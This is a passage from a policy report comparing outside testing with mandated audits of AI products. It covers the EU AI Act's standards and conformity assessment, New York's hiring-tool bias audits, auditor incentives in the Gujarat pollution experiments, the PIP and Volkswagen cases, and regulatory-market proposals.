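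A vendor may comply with the law without following the standards, but must then describe its solution in the technical documentation. Following the standards is safer because an authority that disagrees has to overcome the presumption that the vendor complies. Much of the law's practical meaning therefore depends on the committees that write the standards. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the committees' work is.

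The standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. They adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards, including those on data and accuracy, were still in development in October.

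EN 18286 gives requirements for setting up, running and improving a quality management system in line with Article 17 of the Act, according to *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) from BSI, Britain's national standards body. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the standard a fundamental step towards compliance and notes that it applies to every sector. A standard that covers both credit scoring and cancer detection can hardly prescribe an error rate. A company could therefore follow it and still sell an inaccurate product, although good records and regular reviews should make the company more likely to notice the inaccuracy.

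### Who checks compliance in Europe

Most vendors of Annex III systems will check their own systems, a procedure the Act calls internal control. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the vendor verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that it developed and monitors the product as that documentation describes.

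The alternative is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments divide the work as follows.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The vendor |
| Biometrics, where the vendor has fully applied harmonised standards | The vendor or a notified body, as the vendor prefers |
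| Biometrics, where suitable standards are missing or the vendor has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

The vendor can choose any notified body unless the system is for police, immigration or asylum services, in which case a public authority takes that role. For regulated products, the existing assessment also covers the AI rules, which do not automatically add an outside assessment. A manufacturer that can normally assess its own product may do so only if it has also followed standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements.

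These divisions do not closely match the risk of bias. Hiring software can disadvantage thousands of applicants without their knowledge, yet no outside body has to assess it before it goes on sale. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III if internal control proves ineffective and there are enough notified bodies. National authorities can also investigate a product after it goes on sale, and violations of the rules for high-risk systems carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The threat may keep some vendors honest, but it depends on the authority having a reason to investigate.

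A notified body can see much more than an outside tester usually can. Under Annex VII of the Act, it can get full access to the training and test data where relevant, require more tests from the vendor, and run its own if the vendor's are unsatisfactory. It can also examine the model itself, including its parameters, once other reasonable means of checking have failed. This is most of the access that Casper and colleagues want for auditors.

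Vendors also make the first decision about whether the rules apply. A system used for an Annex III purpose can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow preparatory task. The vendor must document that judgement before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the database entry, but a regulator can still see who has claimed the exemption and ask for the reasoning.

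### The European delay

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Union said in the amending law that it postponed the rules because the standards and the national authorities were not ready in time.

The new dates also give vendors more time to sell products that may never have to comply, because systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Many AI products change too often for their makers to benefit for long, but a vendor with a stable product now has a reason not to change it, even to fix faults. Systems intended for public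 authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only bought itself time. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the amendments more cosmetic than real. She is right that the central duties changed little, since vendors must still meet the same requirements on data, accuracy and documentation. It is hard to judge whether those requirements are excessive until the missing standards specify what they involve. There is also no evidence yet on whether the requirements make products more accurate or fair.

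### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

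"Independent" means the auditor did not help build or use the tool and has no financial interest in the employer or vendor. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor, or rely on an audit the vendor commissioned.

The audit must include an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. An invented example shows the calculation.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
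| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Selected | 500 | 300 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |
| Impact ratio | 50 / 50 = 1.00 | 30 / 50 = 0.60 |

The employer must publish these ratios on its website, with the selection rates, the number of applicants, the source of the data, and the dates of the audit and of the tool's introduction. The law sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination, but an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 meets the requirements of Local Law 144 and may keep using the tool, subject to other laws against discrimination.

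The ratio is easy to calculate but can be misread. In a small sample, it can be mostly luck. Choosing 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women also gives 0.60. When most people pass, the ratio can hide a large gap in rejection rates. If a tool accepts 98 percent of men and 90 percent of women, the ratio is 0.92, although women are five times as likely to be turned away. The ratio also doesn't account for who was qualified, so it doesn't measure accuracy or the error rates in the COMPAS dispute.

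Many tools score people instead of selecting them, and for these the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.00. If the employer then interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, it interviews 16 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women. The ratio of interview rates is 0.25, but the rules don't require the published audit to include it.

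Combining employers' data can hide a disparity at one of them too. The rules let several employers share one audit if each has contributed data from its own use of the tool. For example, ten employers might each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Nine select 50 percent of each group, while the tenth selects 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. The combined rates are 50 percent for men and 48 percent for women, so the tenth employer can publish a ratio of 0.96 when its own is 0.60.

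Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. With 10,000 applicants, such a group could have 190 people, enough to detect a gap between 30 and 50 percent with confidence. The employer must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a determined reader can work out the missing ratio.

The rules leave much else to the auditor. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, they do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit can exclude some past data, such as data from a particular period, as long as the choice is disclosed. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) analysed audits conducted under the law in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* and found problems with the metrics, the reliability of the data and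 the demographic groups included. They run a company that sells software for these audits, so they have an interest in more thorough ones, but the examples above confirm the problems with the metrics.

### Few audits and little enforcement

In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would, for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 percent, and notices from 13.

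The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools. Others may have used one and decided that the law did not cover it. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output replaces human judgement, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached in another way. If recruiters say that they also weigh the résumé and the interview, the employer can conclude that it needs no audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where no audit is posted and an outsider cannot tell whether the employer broke the law.

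Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.80. Hiring tools may usually be fair by this measure, but employers with low ratios also had good reason not to publish them, since a published ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so the total could become large, but only for employers the city caught.

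New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 seldom found violations. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025 in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received two. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to ask about such complaints, three quarters of the calls did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

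Relying on complaints was bound to work badly, since few rejected applicants know enough to make one. The comptroller's second look at 32 companies also turned up many more possible violations, which makes the innocent explanation for the missing audits less convincing. Some of the missing audits that Wright and colleagues recorded were probably due to non-compliance, though neither study shows how many.

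For *Auditing Work*, Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) studied the law from the auditors' side, interviewing 16 people with experience of it. They concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The interviews help explain why a legal duty to commission audits produced few useful ones. Two of the researchers also worked on *Null Compliance*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

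Local Law 144 has still led a few employers to publish selection rates by race and sex, which nobody would otherwise have had. Some vendors may also have tested and improved their tools before the first audit, but a study of published reports would miss those improvements. Finding them would require the vendors' internal records or a comparison with an outside test from before the law, and no such comparison seems to exist.

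### Colorado

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 for AI used in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. It would have required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those companies to carry out impact assessments. The legislature delayed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when they use such a system, explain unfavourable outcomes, and let people correct wrong data and ask for human review. Developers will have to document their systems for customers. The new law drops the impact assessments and the general duty of care, and does not require bias audits. A company can comply without changing what its model produces, which weakens the FTC's objection to Colorado's rules, but explanations of single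 results will not reveal a pattern of bias.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Better evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories have had to undergo regular environmental audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations risked losing the client.

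Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half to join a new scheme for two years. The other half continued as before. The new scheme changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so the factory could not choose.
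- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than the usual price.
- Engineers returned to a random sample of factories soon after the audits and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that the true share was 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would let their clients pass. Some auditors probably took no measurements at all, since factories often paid them less than a proper audit cost.

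Under the new scheme, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Some auditors worked in both groups of factories at the same time, and they reported more honestly only where the new rules applied. The false reports under the old system were therefore due at least partly to auditors' financial incentives, not just to the kind of people it attracted.

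Factories in the new scheme then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cleaned up. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. Honest audits would have been less useful to a regulator that could impose only small fines.

Because the changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment might do little without repeat measurements, or the repeat measurements might have been enough without random assignment. Smoke has a definite concentration that a second engineer can measure, but competent auditors can disagree about whether a hiring tool is biased. The scheme would be easiest to apply to AI claims with a settled measure, such as an error rate on an agreed set of cases.

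*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports a related experiment in Gujarat in which some factories received more than twice as many inspections as others. The regulator found more violations at these factories but penalised them no more often, and their average emissions did not fall significantly. The extra inspections went to randomly chosen factories, whereas the regulator had been using its usual inspections to pursue the extreme polluters it was willing to punish. Checking more products may therefore achieve little if the checks miss the worst ones or no penalty follows.

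### An outside assessor that missed a fraud

Europe's notified bodies have long assessed medical devices, and one of their best-known failures involved breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company that PIP had chosen and paid, assessed PIP's quality system repeatedly for more than a decade. PIP knew when the assessors were coming and hid the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had put the implants into hundreds of thousands of women.

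In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the notified body had no general duty under the law then in force to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the company's business records, although it had to act on signs that a device might not comply. An assessor could therefore meet its legal duties by checking paperwork, even if the company was lying. The EU has since required surprise visits to makers of medical devices.

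The AI Act lets notified bodies test a biometric system themselves, so a body that suspects fraud can look for it. But in most cases the vendor chooses and pays the notified body, and vendors might be less likely to choose one known for running its own tests. Systems assessed under internal control don't involve a notified body.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen evaded US emissions limits by exploiting the official test. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer had to show that the car's emissions stayed within legal limits while it ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, which saved fuel and wear.

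In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with portable equipment measuring their exhaust, one of them from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The council wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean, using American models as the example, and had no particular suspicion of Volkswagen. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when California's air regulator tested them on rollers.

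The researchers published their results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, then recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. It admitted cheating in September 2015, when American regulators were refusing to approve its diesels for the next model year. The cheating software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of much larger sums for buying back cars and compensating owners.

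A more independent official test would not have caught the software. California's regulator was independent of Volkswagen, but the cars passed in its laboratory because it used the same test. The outsiders succeeded by testing the cars on the road. But their result was so damaging because the law set a limit to compare it with, and Volkswagen confessed only when regulators threatened its sales. European regulators have since added road tests to their approval process.

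The forthcoming European accuracy standards for AI will be open to the kind of tuning seen on Chatbot Arena if they prescribe a fixed set of test cases that vendors can see in advance.

### Who picks, pays, checks and sees

These schemes differ mainly in who controls the audit and who learns the result.

| Scheme | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessment | Who sees the result |
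|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, internal control | Nobody, since the vendor assesses itself | Vendor | National authorities, after sale | Authorities on request; customers see the stated accuracy |
| EU, notified body | Usually the vendor | Vendor | Authorities that supervise notified bodies | Mostly authorities and the vendor |
| Local Law 144 | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | The city, mainly after complaints | The public, if the employer publishes |
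| Gujarat, old scheme | Factory | Factory | Almost nobody | Regulator |
| Gujarat, new scheme | Chosen at random | Central fund | Engineers who repeat a random sample | Regulator |
| US car approval before 2015 | Manufacturer runs the test | Manufacturer | Regulators, mostly with the same test | Regulator and the public |

Who chooses the auditor matters because a client who makes that choice can replace an auditor who reports problems. Having someone else pay the auditor helps for the same reason, but a central fund that pays too little will still get rushed audits. Someone also has to repeat some of the auditor's work, preferably in a way the vendor cannot predict, or honest auditors will have trouble competing with cheaper ones who make up results.

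The result must then reach somebody who can act on it. In Gujarat, it was enough that the reports reached a regulator that could close factories, even though the public did not see them. Local Law 144 depends on publication, but a job applicant who finds a ratio of 0.60 can do little except apply elsewhere or look for a lawyer.

New York could borrow much of the Gujarat scheme without deciding what ratio is acceptable. The city could require every large employer to state whether it uses an automated hiring tool, assign auditors from an approved list, and pay them from a fee charged to employers. It would also need to check a random sample of audits against the employers' own hiring records. Checking only the arithmetic would catch little, because an auditor who calculates the ratio correctly from incomplete data will still get the wrong answer.

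## What is the case for outside testing over mandated standards, and the case against?

In April 2023 NTIA asked the public how the United States should hold AI companies to account. It received more than 1,440 replies, about 175 of them from organisations (Goodman, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*). Technology companies, trade unions, civil liberties groups and free-market researchers all answered the same questions, so their comments are a convenient record of the disagreement.

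### What the commenters wanted

Most groups that opposed mandatory audits wanted companies to assess themselves, and few asked for more tests by critics. TechNet (2023), an association of technology executives, called compulsory third-party audits "premature" and preferred industry-led standards. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) lists the Business Roundtable and the Developers Alliance among those who wanted self-assessment. Chilson and Rinehart (2023) made the fullest argument for relying on the market. They say in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* that competition, reputation and customer feedback already hold software companies to account. Outside tests fit into that system because customers can use the results to decide when to leave a vendor.

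On the other side, EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023) said that nobody should deploy an AI system until regular, independent testing shows that it is accurate and does not discriminate. Two months later, EPIC and two other advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and AI Now, made a broader proposal in their *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), under which companies would have to prove that their products are not harmful and work as advertised. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, also wanted mandatory audits.

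Others took positions in between. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) reports that PwC, which sells audits, wanted companies to disclose any outside assurance or say that they had none. OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments on testing before release, but supported licences for the most capable future models. NTIA itself recommended a mix, with compulsory independent evaluation for some high-risk systems.

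### Results and paperwork

An outside tester counts a product's errors, whereas a vendor can satisfy many rules by writing documents. Chilson and Rinehart warn of a "box-checking" mentality, in which a company spends money on required disclosures that it could have spent on improving the product. EPIC wants mandates but has a similar worry, citing the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman, who argues that companies turn vague privacy rules into assessments and policies that protect them from liability.

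EPIC proposes a stricter rule that would require yearly audits of accuracy, bias and disparate impact, which means worse results for some groups, whether or not anyone intended them. Independent investigators would judge companies against the substance of anti-discrimination law. These audits would measure results, as outside testing does, so the complaint about paperwork applies mainly to rules about process, such as the European standard on quality management.

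The AI Now Institute objects to relying on audits of any kind, partly because they examine a product's performance and seldom the business behind it. It quotes two researchers who ask whether a system would be just even if it did its task perfectly. Outside tests and certificates can't be used to answer that question, since even a perfectly accurate face search could be one that the police should not run.

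### Speed and immature methods

Outsiders can test a product in its first week on sale and change a faulty method, but a method written into law is much harder to replace. TechNet said that AI auditing, unlike finance, had no established system for certifying auditors, and that compulsory audits could produce inaccurate reports and expose trade secrets. HRPA, a human-resources group, told NTIA there were no accepted standards yet for judging bias. In *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming*, Nonnecke (2024) favoured more oversight but expected standards to take years. She feared early audits would set bad precedents, and pointed out that NIST had identified over 50 types of bias and that fixing one may cause another.

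Outside testers face the same problem, as the COMPAS dispute showed, but nobody has to adopt their methods. In New York, auditors must keep counting scores above the median, a poor measure, until the city changes its rule.

Europe's standards on data and accuracy are still unfinished more than three years after TechNet's comment, which suggests that the methods really were immature. But few audits may happen in the meantime. Protofect, another commenter, told NTIA that companies have little reason to buy outside audits unless the law or their customers demand them. Chilson and Rinehart cite the new firms selling AI certification as a sign that the market is filling the gap. Farley, who also commented, thought the market would probably reward lax audits. Gujarat's old audit scheme supports Farley's view, since auditors there competed for clients who wanted to pass.

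In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation criticised NTIA's recommendations, saying that voluntary frameworks adapt better to a fast-changing technology and that companies should hire more engineers instead of more auditors and lawyers. This is a good argument against detailed rules about methods, but a weaker one against a duty to publish error rates, which a vendor can meet with any technology.

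### Before or after release

A mandate can stop a bad product before anyone uses it, while outside testers usually have to wait until it is on sale. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC compare AI with medicine, where only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved, though they think rules for AI must be faster and more flexible than drug regulation. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) summarises a similar argument by the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski that regulating in advance can prevent harms that a lawsuit could only compensate for.

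However, a test before release cannot show how a product will perform everywhere, as the digital rights group CDT told NTIA. The sepsis model's uneven results across hospitals support this. EPIC agrees that passing such a test does not prove a product is free of problems. Licensing could also delay repairs, because a company might need permission to correct a product already on sale, as the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) warned NTIA. IBM released its new gender classifier 66 days after hearing from researchers, and an approval process could easily have taken longer.

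### Coverage, compulsion and unpaid work

A rule applies to every vendor within its scope, including little-known ones that journalists might overlook. Outside testers choose what to examine, prefer famous products that are easy to obtain, and cannot compel vendors to disclose information or fix problems. The AI Now Institute says that audits place the main burden of accountability on those with the fewest resources. It also credits independent tests, including *Gender Shades*, with galvanising advocacy, so it objects more to a policy that depends on such tests than to the tests themselves. In September 2026 Amba Kak, a director of the institute, called for "a structure that doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job".

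A rule affects only the vendors that somebody checks, and New York has barely checked any. The law could instead strengthen outside testing. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group (2023) asked the government to require access to important AI systems and to scrutinise contract terms that forbid audits. EPIC wanted public money for independent auditors. Both ideas would reduce the weaknesses of outside testing but would cost the state more. The state now spends little on it, partly because universities, charities and volunteers bear the cost.

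### Large firms and capture

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) said that an audit can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, that vendors would pass the cost on to customers, and that some small firms would merge or stay out of the market. A $200,000 audit would cost a vendor with $50 million in sales 0.4 percent of its revenue, and a vendor with $1 million in sales 20 percent. Engine, which represents start-ups, told NTIA that compulsory licensing would create a "regulatory moat".

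Another commenter, the Certification Working Group, replied that audits are cheap compared with developing an AI system. This argument is more convincing for a large language model than for a small company's essay detector. NTIA thought regulators could reduce the cost, for example by letting auditors ask specific questions instead of obtaining all the underlying data, or by helping firms comply.

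Chilson and Rinehart also fear regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to suit themselves, and they would keep audits but make them voluntary. AI Now shares this fear but prefers firm prohibitions, which leave companies less to interpret. It says the technology industry has already taken a leading role in AI auditing. The framework it wrote with Accountable Tech and EPIC would ban fully automated hiring, for instance, leaving no such product to audit. Vendors could also capture outside testers by offering them grants and access.

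### Shavell's four factors

Economists have long studied a similar choice, between making people pay for harm after they cause it and regulating their conduct beforehand. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer is likely to be sued, and administrative cost.

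Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses the first three mathematically. A firm spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) that it will cause harm worth h. The best amount of care for society minimises

x + p(x) × h

If victims sue with probability q, and the firm has assets of y, the firm will instead minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

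where min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. The firm therefore takes too little care if it might escape a lawsuit or could not pay in full. A regulator can demand more care, but it does not know each firm's h, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm.

In an invented example, a vendor that spends x thousand dollars on care reduces the chance of harm to 1 / (1 + x). A low-risk vendor's product could do $4,000 of harm and a high-risk vendor's $196,000. Both vendors could pay for the harm, but victims sue only a quarter of the time. The total cost is what both vendors spend on care plus the expected harm.

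| | Low-risk vendor spends | High-risk vendor spends | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $1,000 | $13,000 | $30,000 |
| Lawsuits only | $0 | $6,000 | $38,000 |
| One standard for both | $9,000 | $9,000 | $38,000 |
| Standard of $1,000, plus lawsuits | $1,000 | $6,000 | $37,000 |

Lawsuits and the single standard do equally badly here. With lawsuits alone, both vendors are too careless. The standard makes the low-risk vendor spend nine times the ideal amount, while the high-risk vendor still spends too little. Combining a low standard with lawsuits is slightly better. Shavell found that a combination is often best, because the threat of a lawsuit pushes riskier firms to do more than the minimum. But if that threat is weak enough, it adds nothing to regulation.

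Shavell's first factor, knowledge, usually favours liability for AI claims, because a vendor knows its product better than a regulator does. But Workado had not tested its detector on the kind of text its customers submitted. Shavell's model also allows for facts that only the regulator knows. For example, NIST has tested face recognition from many companies, and may know better than any of them how error rates tend to vary between groups.

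One wrongful rejection may do limited harm, but a small vendor's software can wrongly reject thousands of people, and the vendor may be unable to pay for the total harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which is about the most advanced AI, says large firms can also cause more harm than they can pay for, and cites strong evidence from environmental law that this happens in practice.

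The chance that a company will escape a lawsuit strengthens the case for regulation, especially on bias. Anti-discrimination laws already cover AI used in hiring, housing and lending, as TechNet points out, but a rejected applicant seldom has the evidence to bring a case. Testing can produce that evidence, which gives companies a reason not to test. The Chamber of Commerce therefore wanted any law on algorithmic bias to include a defence for companies that test their own systems and act on the results.

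Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) points out that a court examines a firm's care only after harm occurs, while a regulator must check firms whether or not they cause any. If one product in a hundred does harm, courts need to examine only that one. Outside testing is more like regulation in this respect, since testers spend time on good products too.

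More importantly, a published test, unlike liability, does not make the vendor pay for the harm. The vendor may lose sales, but buyers decide how much. In the example, suppose there is a one-in-four chance that somebody tests the high-risk vendor's product and publishes the result, and that publication would cost the vendor $36,000 in sales. Without lawsuits or regulation, the vendor would spend only $2,000 on care instead of the ideal $13,000. If its customers did not mind the fault, as British police put up with false matches, it would spend nothing. A famous company might lose more in sales than the harm it caused, and so spend too much on care. But a test can reveal a fault before it harms anyone, and testers do not have to show that it harmed them.

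### Performance and design standards

Some objections to mandates are really objections to design standards. A rule that requires a certain number of training images is easy to enforce, but it could force vendors to keep collecting images after someone has found a better way to reduce errors. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* quotes OMB, which prefers performance standards because they let companies reach the objective more cheaply. The Mercatus Center says well-crafted performance standards are often more effective too.

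In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), the law professor Cary Coglianese calls the superiority of performance standards "largely theoretical" and says we know surprisingly little about how they work in practice. They depend on reliable measurement, and a company can cheat, as Volkswagen did. A company can also meet the letter of a standard without serving its purpose. The standards don't prevent conflict either, since businesses and environmental groups have often sued over American emissions limits.

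Coglianese also warns that regulators may pursue one goal at the expense of others. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults also struggled to open them and left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. The first airbag tests used dummies the size of an average man, and the airbags that passed put children and smaller adults at greater risk. An AI standard could fail in similar ways. An essay detector that never flags anything meets any limit on false positives, so the regulator would also have to limit how much AI writing it misses. A limit on overall error, tested mostly on lighter-skinned faces, could allow a system that makes many more errors on darker-skinned faces.

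Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes Not Guardrails*, do not expect lawsuits to work well either for AI that has many uses and whose performance is hard to monitor. They therefore prefer management-based regulation, which leaves the risk plan to each company. This suits a varied technology, but it also gives companies the kind of discretion that EPIC says they have used to protect themselves.

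Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) of ICLE want federal agencies to replace rules written with human workers in mind with performance-based ones. ICLE, which receives money from companies on various sides of these debates, also wants Congress to override state and local laws on how companies design AI. If Congress did so without setting limits on error rates, AI vendors would face fewer design rules and have no new duty to be accurate.

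### A résumé screener under both regimes

Suppose a company sells software that decides which job applicants a recruiter will see. It has 200 customers, each with 1,000 applicants a year. The company advertises that the software agrees with experienced recruiters 90 percent of the time and is free of bias, but the software has three faults:

- It agrees with recruiters 90 percent of the time on office jobs but only 70 percent on warehouse jobs.
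- It passes 40 percent of applicants with typically white names and 34 percent of equally qualified applicants with typically Black names.
- It rejects nearly everyone with a career gap of more than a year, which describes 10 percent of the women and 2 percent of the men.

With outside testing alone, the software goes on sale in January. The company refuses to sell to researchers, but in June one of its customers lets a university team use its account. The team submits 2,000 résumés twice, changing only the names, and finds the gap of six percentage points, which is too large to be due to chance. It publishes the result the following March, 14 months after release, by which time the software has screened about 233,000 people. The work costs the university $60,000.

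The company could fix this fault quickly by hiding names from the software, but nothing obliges it to. The researchers do not find the fault with the warehouse jobs, since a paired test does not measure accuracy. An employer could find that fault by having its own recruiters judge a sample of applications, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

Now suppose a law requires an honest independent audit before release and every year afterwards. The auditor must check the accuracy figure for each type of job, and no impact ratio for race or sex may fall below 0.80. The audit costs $200,000 and delays the launch by three months. The auditor finds the problem with warehouse jobs before the software rejects anyone, and the company must correct either the software or the claim.

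But the ratio for names is 34 / 40, or 0.85, so the software passes. The career gaps reduce women's pass rate to about 36 percent, compared with 39 percent for men, a ratio of 0.92, which also passes easily. If the company charges its customers for the whole cost of the audit, each pays $1,000 more. A rival with ten customers would have to charge each of them $20,000 more. The state must also pay people to check that companies get their audits.

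| | Outside testing | Mandated audit |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 14 months after release | Before release |
| Low accuracy on warehouse jobs | Missed, unless an employer checks | Found |
| Lower scores for Black applicants' names | Found | Within the legal limit |
| Rejection for career gaps | Missed | Missed |
| Cost of the test | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Who pays | University | Company, then its customers |

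Another researcher could find the last fault by submitting the same résumés with and without a career gap, but would have to think of the test and get access to the software. The auditor could run the same test, but the law does not require it. If the software rejected a woman because she had spent two years looking after a child, she would probably not know the reason under either system.

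## Can outside evaluators be given a legal role?

Outside testers can examine whatever they like but have no right to see a vendor's records. The auditors of New York's hiring tools have a legal role, but the employers or vendors choose and pay them. Several recent proposals would give private evaluators a larger legal role, such as a right to see internal documents or a duty to report to a regulator. Whether evaluators would perform that role honestly depends largely on who hires them and what they lose by being lenient.

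### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance, has developed an approach called regulatory markets, in which the government decides what results it wants, licenses private regulators, and requires AI developers to pay one of them for oversight. The regulators choose their own methods and compete for clients. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* presents supporters' argument that officials understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it and that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has argued for a similar system, which he compares to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. The private bodies in such schemes are called independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

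Suppose the law allowed essay detectors to wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of honest essays from any group of students. One independent verification organization (IVO) might test detectors on essays it kept secret, while another might inspect the training data and investigate students' complaints. An IVO that found a flaw in its method could replace the method quickly, whereas New York's auditors must wait for the city to change its rules.

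But vendors could also look for the IVO most likely to pass them. The government's main defence is to take away the licence of any IVO that passes bad products, a threat that should work better on IVOs with many clients. Suppose an IVO has n clients who all pay the same, and it loses any client it fails. It loses 1/n of its business if it fails a bad product, but all of it if it passes the product and the government finds out. An IVO that cares only about money will therefore be honest only if the chance of getting caught is more than 1/n, which is 2 percent for an IVO with 50 clients and 50 percent for one with two.

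A market with many small vendors is therefore easier to police than one with a few large ones. The government might also hesitate to close one of only two or three IVOs, because that IVO's clients might not find another.

### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed American version of this idea, in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill went to two committees, and LegiScan's tracking page (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026) showed no further action as of September.

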